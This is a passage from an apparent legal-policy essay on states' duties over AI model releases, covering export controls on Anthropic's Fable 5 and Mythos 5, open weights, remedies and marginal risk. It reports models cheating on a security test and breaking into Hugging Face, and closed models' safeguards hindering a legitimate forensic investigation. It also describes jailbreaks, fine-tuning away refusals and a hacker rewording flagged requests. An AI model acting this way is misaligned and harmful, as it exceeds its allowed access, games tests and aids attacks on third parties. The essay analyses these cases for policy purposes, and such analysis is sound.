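The rule never had much practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), criticized the rule for burdening companies and for damaging relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. The announcement did not formally repeal the rule, however. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that it remained in effect after a ruling by the Government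 Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Another firm, Miller & Chevalier, noted that BIS planned to formally rescind it by the end of the 2026 fiscal year.

### The June 2026 directive

The next attempt concerned models with unpublished weights. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted organisations working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

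Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a Commerce Department letter, received on 12 June, that ordered the company to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

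Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that the two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the method gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the model or withdraw it. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Its later tests supported this, since every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it is specific enough for others to check.

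The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was no longer needed to give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

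The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

C would cite this episode against any government that claimed it was powerless to act. Anthropic withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people within hours of receiving a letter. But it could act that quickly because it ran the models itself and could switch them off.

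### Hosted access and published weights

It is much less clear whether the government had the legal power to send the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The letter relied on a provision about military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China. But the letter covered nearly all foreigners and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

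Rozenshtein considers whether the government was controlling the models' weights, their dangerous answers or access to them. Weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but Anthropic's weights never leave its servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who work with them. The government could control dangerous answers because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. The Harvard essay objects that the letter required a licence for the models, not for particular answers. That leaves access, but it is far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

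The government's best argument rests on distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. If access lets a foreign laboratory extract much of what a model can do, perhaps providing that access should count as releasing the technology. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, which is not a deemed export when given to a foreigner in the United States, even though an expert can laboriously work out a program's source code from it.

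The comparison fits foreigners inside the country better than users abroad, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. But users of a hosted model receive only its answers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The sceptics seem to have the better argument. Lifting the controls did not settle the question, and a company had already challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

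Everyone who downloads published weights gets the whole working model, so it is clear what leaves the country. The Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology. Yet Reddie observes that open-weight models have so far avoided US export restrictions because nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

| What happens | What leaves the United States | Treatment under US export rules |
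|---|---|---|
| A company sends powerful closed weights to a data centre abroad | The whole model | Licence required by the January 2025 rule, which officials do not enforce |
| A foreigner uses a hosted model | Answers only | Normally no licence, except for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| A developer publishes weights | The whole model | No licence |
| Someone posts a file for printing a gun | The whole file | Still under control |

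For C, this is nearly backwards, because the government acted against the models that their developer could monitor and correct but has not acted against those that nobody can.

Closing the gap would not be simple. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and that people could still get the models through theft or intermediaries. It proposes instead that developers assess each model and restrict only the riskier ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is more hopeful about export controls, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

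C could accept most of this criticism. A rule that screened downloaders by nationality would do little to protect C's hospitals. The group in B could ask a friend in A to download the file, so C needs a control on the decision to publish.

### The Dutch licence for the H5N1 papers

The Netherlands has tried to control a scientific publication as an export. By 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier and colleagues at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, so the virus might also have been able to spread between humans. Fouchier wanted to publish the methods in the journal *Science*.

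The Dutch government had not expected the alarm this caused in the United States. It saw an export licence as the only instrument available, according to slides hosted by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021). CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported that in March 2012 the health minister told parliament that sending the study's details outside the European Union required a licence, and that the government would consider the health and safety risks before granting one. Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence, which carried a penalty of up to six years in prison, but he eventually applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April, and the paper was published.

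The medical centre went to court anyway, hoping to overturn the principle that scientists need export licences to publish. On 20 September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar studies would also need a permit in future.

The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the appeal judges saw no case to decide, since Fouchier had applied for and received a licence. They did not decide whether publication is subject to export control. C can therefore cite the case as an example of what a government did, but not as a binding precedent.

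In this case, officials used an existing law to review a publication before it appeared, because of what strangers might do with the information, and the process took weeks. The government then allowed the full paper to be published, which shows how lightly such a power may be used. If State A had reviewed its developer's model in the same way and then approved the release, State C would have to challenge the quality of the review.

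### Free expression as a limit

A could answer that a free country may not make people ask permission to publish. American courts considered this argument in the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges held that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a restriction imposed before publication). The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a larger panel could decide. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeal court agreed that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects source code, but it sent the case back to a lower court without striking down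 the rules.

The regulations that followed are a compromise. Posting controlled encryption software on a website that foreigners can reach still counts as an export unless the person posting it takes precautions. But public source code is exempt if it meets further conditions, which sometimes include notifying the government. C could ask A for something equally modest, such as notice before a release.

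Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system for them to include First Amendment protections either way. The case for calling weights speech looks weaker than it was for source code, because programmers read each other's code and learn ideas from it, whereas nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way.

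Even a clear constitutional right would not be a complete defence against C. Under article 32 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state responsible for a breach cannot use its internal law to justify failing to meet the obligations that follow, and the *Alabama* arbitrators rejected a similar excuse from Britain. A needs a limit that comes from international law itself. The International Court of Justice recognised such limits in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, observing that even when a state is trying to prevent genocide, it may act only within international law.

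Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds, "regardless of frontiers". The freedom probably covers model weights, whether or not they express an idea, and it protects the people who want to download them as well as the developer. A state may restrict it only by law, and only where necessary to respect the rights or reputations of others or to protect national security, public order, public health or morals.

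Protecting C's patients fits fairly naturally under the rights of others or public health. So article 19 does not forbid A to act, but it affects what C can ask for. A short delay while a public body tests a powerful model would be much easier to justify than a ban on every release. The law would also have to be accessible and precise enough for people to follow. A private letter that took effect at once and gave no details of the danger, like the one Anthropic received, would be a poor template. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

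The Covenant would help the United States, which has ratified it, more than China, which has signed but not ratified it. A Chinese government defending a failure to restrict a release could not rely on article 19 as a treaty obligation and would have to argue that customary law protects the same freedom.

### Whose security the controls protect

These laws help C much more in showing that A could have acted than in showing that A had a duty to act. The controls would count toward a customary duty only if governments believed international law required them, but American officials justified theirs on grounds of US security and foreign policy.

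The design of the controls fits that explanation. The 2025 rule sorted destinations by the risk that weights would reach America's rivals, and the June directive sorted users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 to attack a hospital in C, while a nurse at that hospital would have lost access. A government trying to prevent harm to other countries would have no reason to restrict access by nationality.

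States control exports partly for the benefit of others. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, lists regional stability among the purposes of US export controls, along with keeping weapons from people who would use them for terrorism or human rights abuses. The Dutch minister cited health and safety, although a flu pandemic would have reached the Netherlands too. For items related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, states also act under an international obligation. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to maintain effective export controls on these items, partly to keep them from terrorists.

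C could base an argument on that resolution if the model had helped somebody make a biological weapon, but not if it had helped with an ordinary attack on hospital computers. An obligation imposed by the Security Council, like one in an arms export treaty, does not prove that customary international law already required the same thing.

A's motives matter less once C has established the duty from other sources, because due diligence concerns what a state did, not why. If A already reviewed releases to protect its own power grid, C could argue that considering foreign hospitals in the same review would have taken little extra work.

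## What it means that a release cannot be undone

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, every downloaded copy would have stayed in use despite the Commerce Department's letter. C would argue that A must therefore take special care over a decision nobody can reverse. C is partly right, but "irreversible" has three possible meanings, each with different legal consequences: nobody can recall the file, nobody can repair the harm, or nobody can reduce the danger afterwards.

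### Recall, repair and remaining danger

A model that cannot be recalled does not necessarily cause lasting damage. Suppose a developer publishes a model that is good at exploiting one flaw in a popular brand of shop till, and thieves use it to steal from shops. Nobody can recall all the copies, but insurers can repay the shops. Once the manufacturer has fixed the flaw and the shops have installed the update, the model no longer helps thieves steal from the tills.

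Harm can be irreversible even when the developer keeps full control of the model. If a nurse follows a hosted model's incorrect drug dosage, the patient may die before anyone notices the error. The developer can then take the model offline and correct it to protect other patients, but cannot reverse the death.

A danger can also remain after the developer withdraws the model and someone makes up for the harm. Suppose a hosted model shows a fraudster how to make old electricity meters record too little, and the fraudster posts the trick online. The developer withdraws the model and the electricity company recovers its money. But nobody can update the software in those meters, so the trick will work as long as they are in use.

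Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". This is true of every release, including the harmless ones, so C needs more than the fact that the release cannot be undone. In the test case, some of the harm is reversible and some is not. Technicians can rebuild the hospitals' computers, but nobody can bring back a patient who died while the computers were down. How far the danger persists depends on what defenders do next.

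### A continuing duty with little left to regulate

International law normally allows for dangers that people discover late. Under the International Law Commission's Prevention Articles, a state has a continuing obligation to take appropriate measures to identify risky activities. The Commission gives the examples of an earthquake making a reservoir unsafe and scientists discovering a weakness in a structure or material already in use. The state can then order the owner to repair or close the structure. Similarly, the Trail Smelter plant was still running, so the tribunal could have recorders attached to it.

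After a release, A can monitor very little of what is done with the model. It can regulate the official download page and any company on its territory that hosts the model, but not the machines of the group in B. If researchers find a serious danger six months later, A still has the same duty to respond, but it can no longer take most of the measures that would have met that duty. Britain had a similar problem when its order to detain the *Alabama* arrived after the ship had sailed.

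Because released weights cannot be recalled, most of the care has to come before publication. A's officials ought to investigate the risks more thoroughly than they would for an activity they could stop later. If they can close a factory next year, they may reasonably leave some questions about it open this year, but they cannot reverse a decision to allow the release of weights. Even so, A was not at fault for allowing a release if no properly informed observer could have seen the danger at the time.

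The International Court of Justice also treated irreversibility as a reason for care in *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its share of the works, and Czechoslovakia then built a substitute and diverted the river into it in October 1992. The court said that protecting the environment requires vigilance and prevention, because damage is often irreversible and reparation has inherent limits. It added that states must give proper weight to new standards both when planning new activities and when continuing old ones.

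C can use this passage only in part. The court was describing damage to nature, not the decision to build a dam. Engineers can open a dam, but a dead wetland may never recover. By analogy, the passage supports requiring strict care where a model could get patients killed, but not merely because the file will stay in circulation.

Other authorities on irreversible harm also concern the environment. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, examines proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. The article quotes two dissenting judges in the pulp mills dispute, who thought a preventive logic especially convincing where irreversible harm is at stake. It also cites an advisory opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which called for a stringent standard where the risk of serious and irreversible environmental harm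 is high.

Sulyok also describes a much stronger reading of the duty, under which states would have to give up a technology until they could rule out cross-border harm with certainty. That would forbid almost every capable open-weight model, including those that clinics run to protect patient data. The reading is more persuasive for sunlight reflection, which on some projections would change the weather abroad even if everyone used it as intended. But this reading is also hard to reconcile with the International Law Commission's view that due diligence does not guarantee the complete elimination of risk. Irreversibility is a reason for more care before a release, but not for a ban.

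### Cessation and restitution for a copied file

If C wins, a court could order cessation, which means ending an ongoing wrong, or restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before the wrong.

To demand cessation, C has to show that A's breach is continuing. Under article 14 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a breach that is not continuing occurs when the state acts, even if its effects go on. A would say that any breach ended on the day of the release and that the circulating copies are its effects. But under the same article, a state that fails to prevent an event is in breach for as long as the event lasts. C would say that the event is the distribution of the file, not the attack. C has the better argument while a server in A is still sending out copies, since A could stop it and does not.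 Once nobody in A distributes the model, A's description seems more natural.

According to the commentary in the United Nations' *Article 30. Cessation and non-repetition*, cessation applies to omissions as well as acts, and it can remain due even when a return to the earlier situation is impossible. C could therefore demand that A close the download page, even though this would not retrieve copies already downloaded. Cessation is also not subject to the proportionality limits that apply to restitution. This exemption is of limited help to C, because A's underlying duty requires only reasonable measures. If closing the page would be pointless, A may not have breached that duty by leaving it open.

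Full restitution would leave only the developer with the weights. Under article 35 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state does not owe restitution that is materially impossible, or that would impose a burden out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution instead of compensation. Retrieving every copy is impossible. However, the Commission says that a state may still owe partial restitution, and that legal or political obstacles alone do not make restitution impossible. State A could not refuse to delete the copies on its own public servers just because its law gave no official the power to do so.

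People who downloaded the model for honest purposes complicate even partial restitution. In the *Forests of Central Rhodope* arbitration of 1933, the arbitrator refused to order the return of forests, partly because third parties had acquired rights in them since the taking. The International Law Commission says it matters whether such third parties acted in good faith and without notice of the claim. A clinic that downloaded K3 under Moonshot's licence would normally satisfy both conditions.

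A court ruling years after a release would also have to work with the situation as it then stood. When the judges ruled on the Danube dispute in 1997, the new power plant had been running for nearly five years. They thought it would be "out of touch with reality" to order the works demolished, since the existing structures could serve the treaty's purposes. Both states had broken the treaty, so the ruling does not mean that states will generally be rewarded for acting first. Still, by the time of a judgment on K3 in 2031, hardly anyone would be using the model.

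C would then be left with compensation, which becomes more important when restitution is unavailable, and guarantees of non-repetition. The guarantees may be more useful, because C could ask A to change its law so that the next model does not leave the country in the same way. But such guarantees are exceptional, and C could probably not dictate their content. In the LaGrand case, Germany complained that the United States had failed to tell arrested Germans of their right to consular help. The International Court of Justice accepted an American commitment to carry out specific measures as a sufficient general assurance, and left the United States to choose how to meet its obligation to review any future cases of this kind.

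### An urgent order before the release

Since later remedies are so weak, C might ask the International Court of Justice to prevent a release. The court can order provisional measures to protect a state's rights until it decides the case. It must first find that it probably has jurisdiction, that the rights C claims are at least plausible, and that those rights face a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment.

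A court would have little time to order a halt before a release, but perhaps enough. Moonshot gave eleven days' notice of its release. In LaGrand, Germany asked the International Court of Justice for an order the day before Arizona was due to execute a German national, and the court issued one within about 24 hours. Arizona executed him anyway. The court later held that its provisional measures are binding, but a government may still fail to comply in time.

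The three meanings matter most when C tries to prove irreparable harm. Showing that nobody can recall the weights would not be enough, because the test concerns harm to C's rights. C would need evidence that patients were likely to die and that the danger was imminent. In 2006 the court refused to halt the building of pulp mills in Uruguay, partly because the mills would not begin operating for at least a year. C could more easily show that the danger was imminent, because a model is usable as soon as the developer publishes it. But its evidence that harm was likely might be weaker. K3 usually failed to complete the simulated attack on a small company network, and a judge could fairly call an attack on C's hospitals in particular speculative.

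A would add that it had not yet done anything wrong. In the Danube case, the court found that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the river, not when it built the works that made the diversion possible. Training a model and preparing the files look like building those works. Before the court's 2025 climate opinion, Sulyok had found no judgment that held a state in breach of the duty of prevention without material harm. But a state asking for provisional measures need not prove a completed breach. In 1973 the court told France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia, without first ruling on whether the tests were lawful. France continued testing.

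C would also have an advantage that applicants often lack, because an order to hold back a file for a few months is easy to lift and the developer would still have the file.

The main obstacle is jurisdiction. The court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority in some form. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Unless a treaty between the parties gave the court jurisdiction over such disputes, C could not bring a case. C might instead ask a domestic court in A to stop the developer. That court would have power over the company, but it would apply A's own law, which may contain no such remedy.

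### What a state can still do after a release

The duty continues after the weights are public. Under article 3 of the Prevention Articles, a state that cannot fully prevent harm must use its best efforts to minimise the risk, so A cannot treat its efforts after the release as voluntary.

Removing copies from large platforms helps more than the phrase "no undo button" suggests. It puts off casual offenders, and a file as large as K3's is awkward to share privately. A could also tell companies on its territory to stop selling access to the model. Altered copies are harder to control. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of versions on the platform Hugging Face whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards, including hundreds based on gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. These copies can at least be deleted from the platform, unlike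 those on private disks. Licence terms are also a weak means of control. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

A can also reduce the damage a copy can do. It could tell C which kinds of flaw the model finds most easily, and press software companies in A to fix those first. Bengio and colleagues list measures that would suit C's hospitals, such as dividing a network so that an intruder cannot reach all of it, and keeping offline backups so that staff can rebuild systems without paying a ransom. AI can also help defenders. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. C's technicians could use the published model to look for such flaws too.

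How much defensive measures achieve depends on the danger. A company can send out a software patch in days, though a badly run clinic may take months to install it. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, defenders would need vaccines, medicines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which take far longer to prepare. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI risks. Funding for them is also small. The UK institute's grants for protecting societal systems total up to £4 million, whereas private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

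A released model also matters less as newer ones appear. The leading closed models have recently been less than a year ahead of the leading open ones, so an attacker with a choice will soon prefer something newer than K3. But K3 will remain as capable as it is now, and people will go on fine-tuning it and building better tools around it. A clinic that never updates its software will be as exposed to it in 2028 as in 2026. An old model becomes less dangerous only if defenders improve.

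### The value of waiting

Suppose officials are assessing two models. One developer will only host its model, and the other wants to publish the weights. Each model brings 2 units of benefit a month and has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, in which case it also does 10 units of harm a month. If both stay in use for ten months, until better models replace them, each offers 20 units of benefit against 10 units of expected harm. One month of use or testing will show whether a model is dangerous.

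| Decision | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host at once, withdraw after a month if dangerous | 20 | −8 | 17.2 |
| Publish weights at once | 20 | −80 | 10 |
| Test for one month, publish only if safe | 18 | 0 | 16.2 |
| Test for five months, publish only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The hosted model does far better than immediate publication, although the two looked equally harmful at the start. Officials learn the same thing about both models after a month, but they can use it to stop the harm only if the model is hosted. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value". Delaying publication by a month recovers most of this value, because officials then make the discovery while A can still refuse publication.

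However, waiting has no value of its own. If officials did nothing for a month and then let the developer publish, the expected result would fall from 10 to 9, because everyone would lose a month of net benefit. Five months of testing is also worse than publishing at once, even if the test is perfect.

The figures assume that nobody can reduce the danger after a release. If patches and warnings halved the harm after the first month, immediate publication would be worth 14.5 instead of 10, and the case for delay would be much weaker. Officials could also count irreversibility twice. The two models were equally harmful only if both stayed in use. If officials have already included the possibility of withdrawal in their estimates of harm, they should not add a further penalty for weights that nobody can recall.

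C would also object that the arithmetic adds up gains and losses in different countries. Hosting the dangerous model for a month still causes 10 units of harm, and if those are deaths in C, a better total for the world does little for the people there. This is a fair objection to treating hosted models as safe by default, but it does not strengthen the case for publishing weights.

Developers can also combine the options. Bengio and colleagues describe staged release, in which a developer gives access to progressively larger groups. A developer might host a model for a month and publish the weights if nothing goes wrong. In the example, this is worth as much as hosting alone. But ordinary use of a hosted model does not show what it will do after somebody fine-tunes it for crime, so the developer would have to test that separately. OpenAI ran such a test when it delayed gpt-oss in July 2025.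 It fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models, and released it.

Governments face the same uncertainty when they wait for evidence before regulating. Özcan and colleagues warn that people may discover a dangerous threshold only after someone has released and misused a model that crosses it. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. The two risks are unequal for a release, because A can allow next month what it refuses today but cannot take back a release it has already allowed.

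Even so, delaying a release can cause irreparable harm. Suppose a hospital in C would have used the model to find a flaw in its own network, but attackers using another tool find the flaw first. A can still approve the release later, but that would not help the patients harmed by the attack.

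## How much risk one release adds when others would release too

C's third premise is that A could have foreseen the danger and that the release added to it. A good test report is strong evidence that A could have foreseen the danger. It is harder to prove that the release added to it, because the group in B had other tools before the release and might have found a similar model elsewhere soon afterwards.

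Added risk, which AI researchers usually call marginal risk, is the risk a release creates beyond what closed models, other open-weight models and existing tools already create. The estimate depends heavily on what the group could otherwise have used. K3 adds little risk if a hosted model would give the same help to anyone who lied about their purpose. It adds much more if hosted models would refuse and every older open-weight model would get stuck halfway through the attack. The estimate also depends on the date, because other models may match a leading model within months.

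### How far open models trail closed ones

In its July 2026 comparison, AISI measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. It took a leading open-weight model, found the closed models that did about as well on hacking tasks, and compared the release dates. One set had 70 short exercises in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

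On the simulated company network later used to test K3, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months for general AI performance, based on other organisations' data.

The July figure covers only hacking ability, and the simulated networks had no defenders. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

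A gap in months also does not show how large the difference in ability is. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps, and AISI did not predict whether later open-weight models would match the jumps themselves. K3 had not fully matched them in July, when the two best closed models completed the simulated attack in six and seven of ten attempts and K3 completed it in one.

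The difference between K3 and earlier open-weight models may matter more for C. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 scored 32% on the test of Chrome flaws, against 24% for GLM-5.2, and got six steps further on average in the network attack. The earlier successes they mention on that network all came from closed models. So K3 did add some capability for an attacker who could use only open-weight models.

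An attacker who can also use closed models gains less from K3, but the published scores do not show how much less. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas a criminal with an ordinary account has to get past those safeguards.

Price can also affect how much risk a release adds. AISI estimated from advertised prices that one long run on the simulated network cost about 85 US dollars with either of two closed Anthropic models, 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the others, but the difference in price would still matter to a gang that wanted to try attacking hundreds of clinics.

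### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions, and assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

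The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

The biology training worked better than the hacking training. The altered model was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison, though often only slightly. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model on all but one of the in-house biology tests. The hacking training hardly helped, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

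Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what was available. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests.

This is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of added risk, but it has weaknesses that could bias it in either direction. The researchers did not give rival open-weight models the same harmful training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. They also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have made the model more capable than they did. Most of the tests measured harmless skills that an attacker would need, not actual attempts to cause harm.

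OpenAI was also judging its own product, though the outside tests reduce that concern somewhat. But a finding about gpt-oss in August 2025 cannot show how much risk K3 added almost a year later.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The tasks represented steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet without AI.

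Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference could have been due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

The models may still have helped novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When they later combined the results from all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

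Participants in the trial used closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, which is a reasonable stand-in for an open-weight model of similar ability without safeguards. The trial compared this with using the internet without AI, so it helps show whether models add to older tools, but not whether one more release adds to the models people already have.

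The results are also weak evidence about experts, or about the newer models that novices can use in late 2026. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They warned against treating the result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers with an interest in reassuring results, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

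### Attacks with closed models

The best-documented AI-assisted crimes do not necessarily involve open-weight models. Uren (2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS obtained a copy of his working files. He was careless enough to edit his CV on a server he was using for attacks. The models researched targets and wrote much of the attack code, though his instructions were often vague.

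He told the models that the companies had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and carried on.

A would use this case to argue that an ordinary criminal did not need its developer's model. Uren goes further, saying the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a person's own machine. This claim is an informed judgement rather than a test result. If open-weight and company-controlled models are interchangeable for this work, a release adds little today, but it would still give the hacker a tool that no company could take away.

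An equally well-documented attack that used an open-weight model is harder to find. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because no provider has records of what people do with models they run on their own machines. OALABS found the Addis Ababa case through the attacker's own files, which could also have revealed the use of an open-weight model, but investigators cannot count on attackers being so careless.

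Closed models can also do damage with no criminal involved. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test, for which OpenAI had switched off their safeguards. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards hindered the work because the evidence contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

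One attack and one investigation show that an estimate of added harm is incomplete if it leaves out the attacks that the model helps people stop or investigate. Two cases are too few to establish whether open weights help attackers or defenders more.

### Two readings of the evidence

Those who see a growing danger focus mainly on the direction of the trend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 post for the company that open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because developers lose control of them. He worries most about biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even at the pace of the American covid vaccine programme.

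Amodei opposes a ban and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest because it sells access to closed models and competes with cheap open-weight ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Amodei's proposal would also apply to Anthropic, which counts in his favour, though a large company can afford tests more easily than a small one. AISI, which has no model to sell, also thinks defenders have only a short time to prepare.

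Others see little extra danger, or think governments can do little about it. Uren argues that routine hacking no longer needs the most advanced models, calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle", and concludes that governments should focus on better security. Google and OpenAI joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in signing the industry letter against restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

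These companies have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out computing power. OpenAI's position is harder to classify, because it sells closed models but has also released open-weight ones. Axios also described it as an ally of Anthropic only days before naming it as a signatory of the letter. Amodei disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and the evidence so far does not settle the question.

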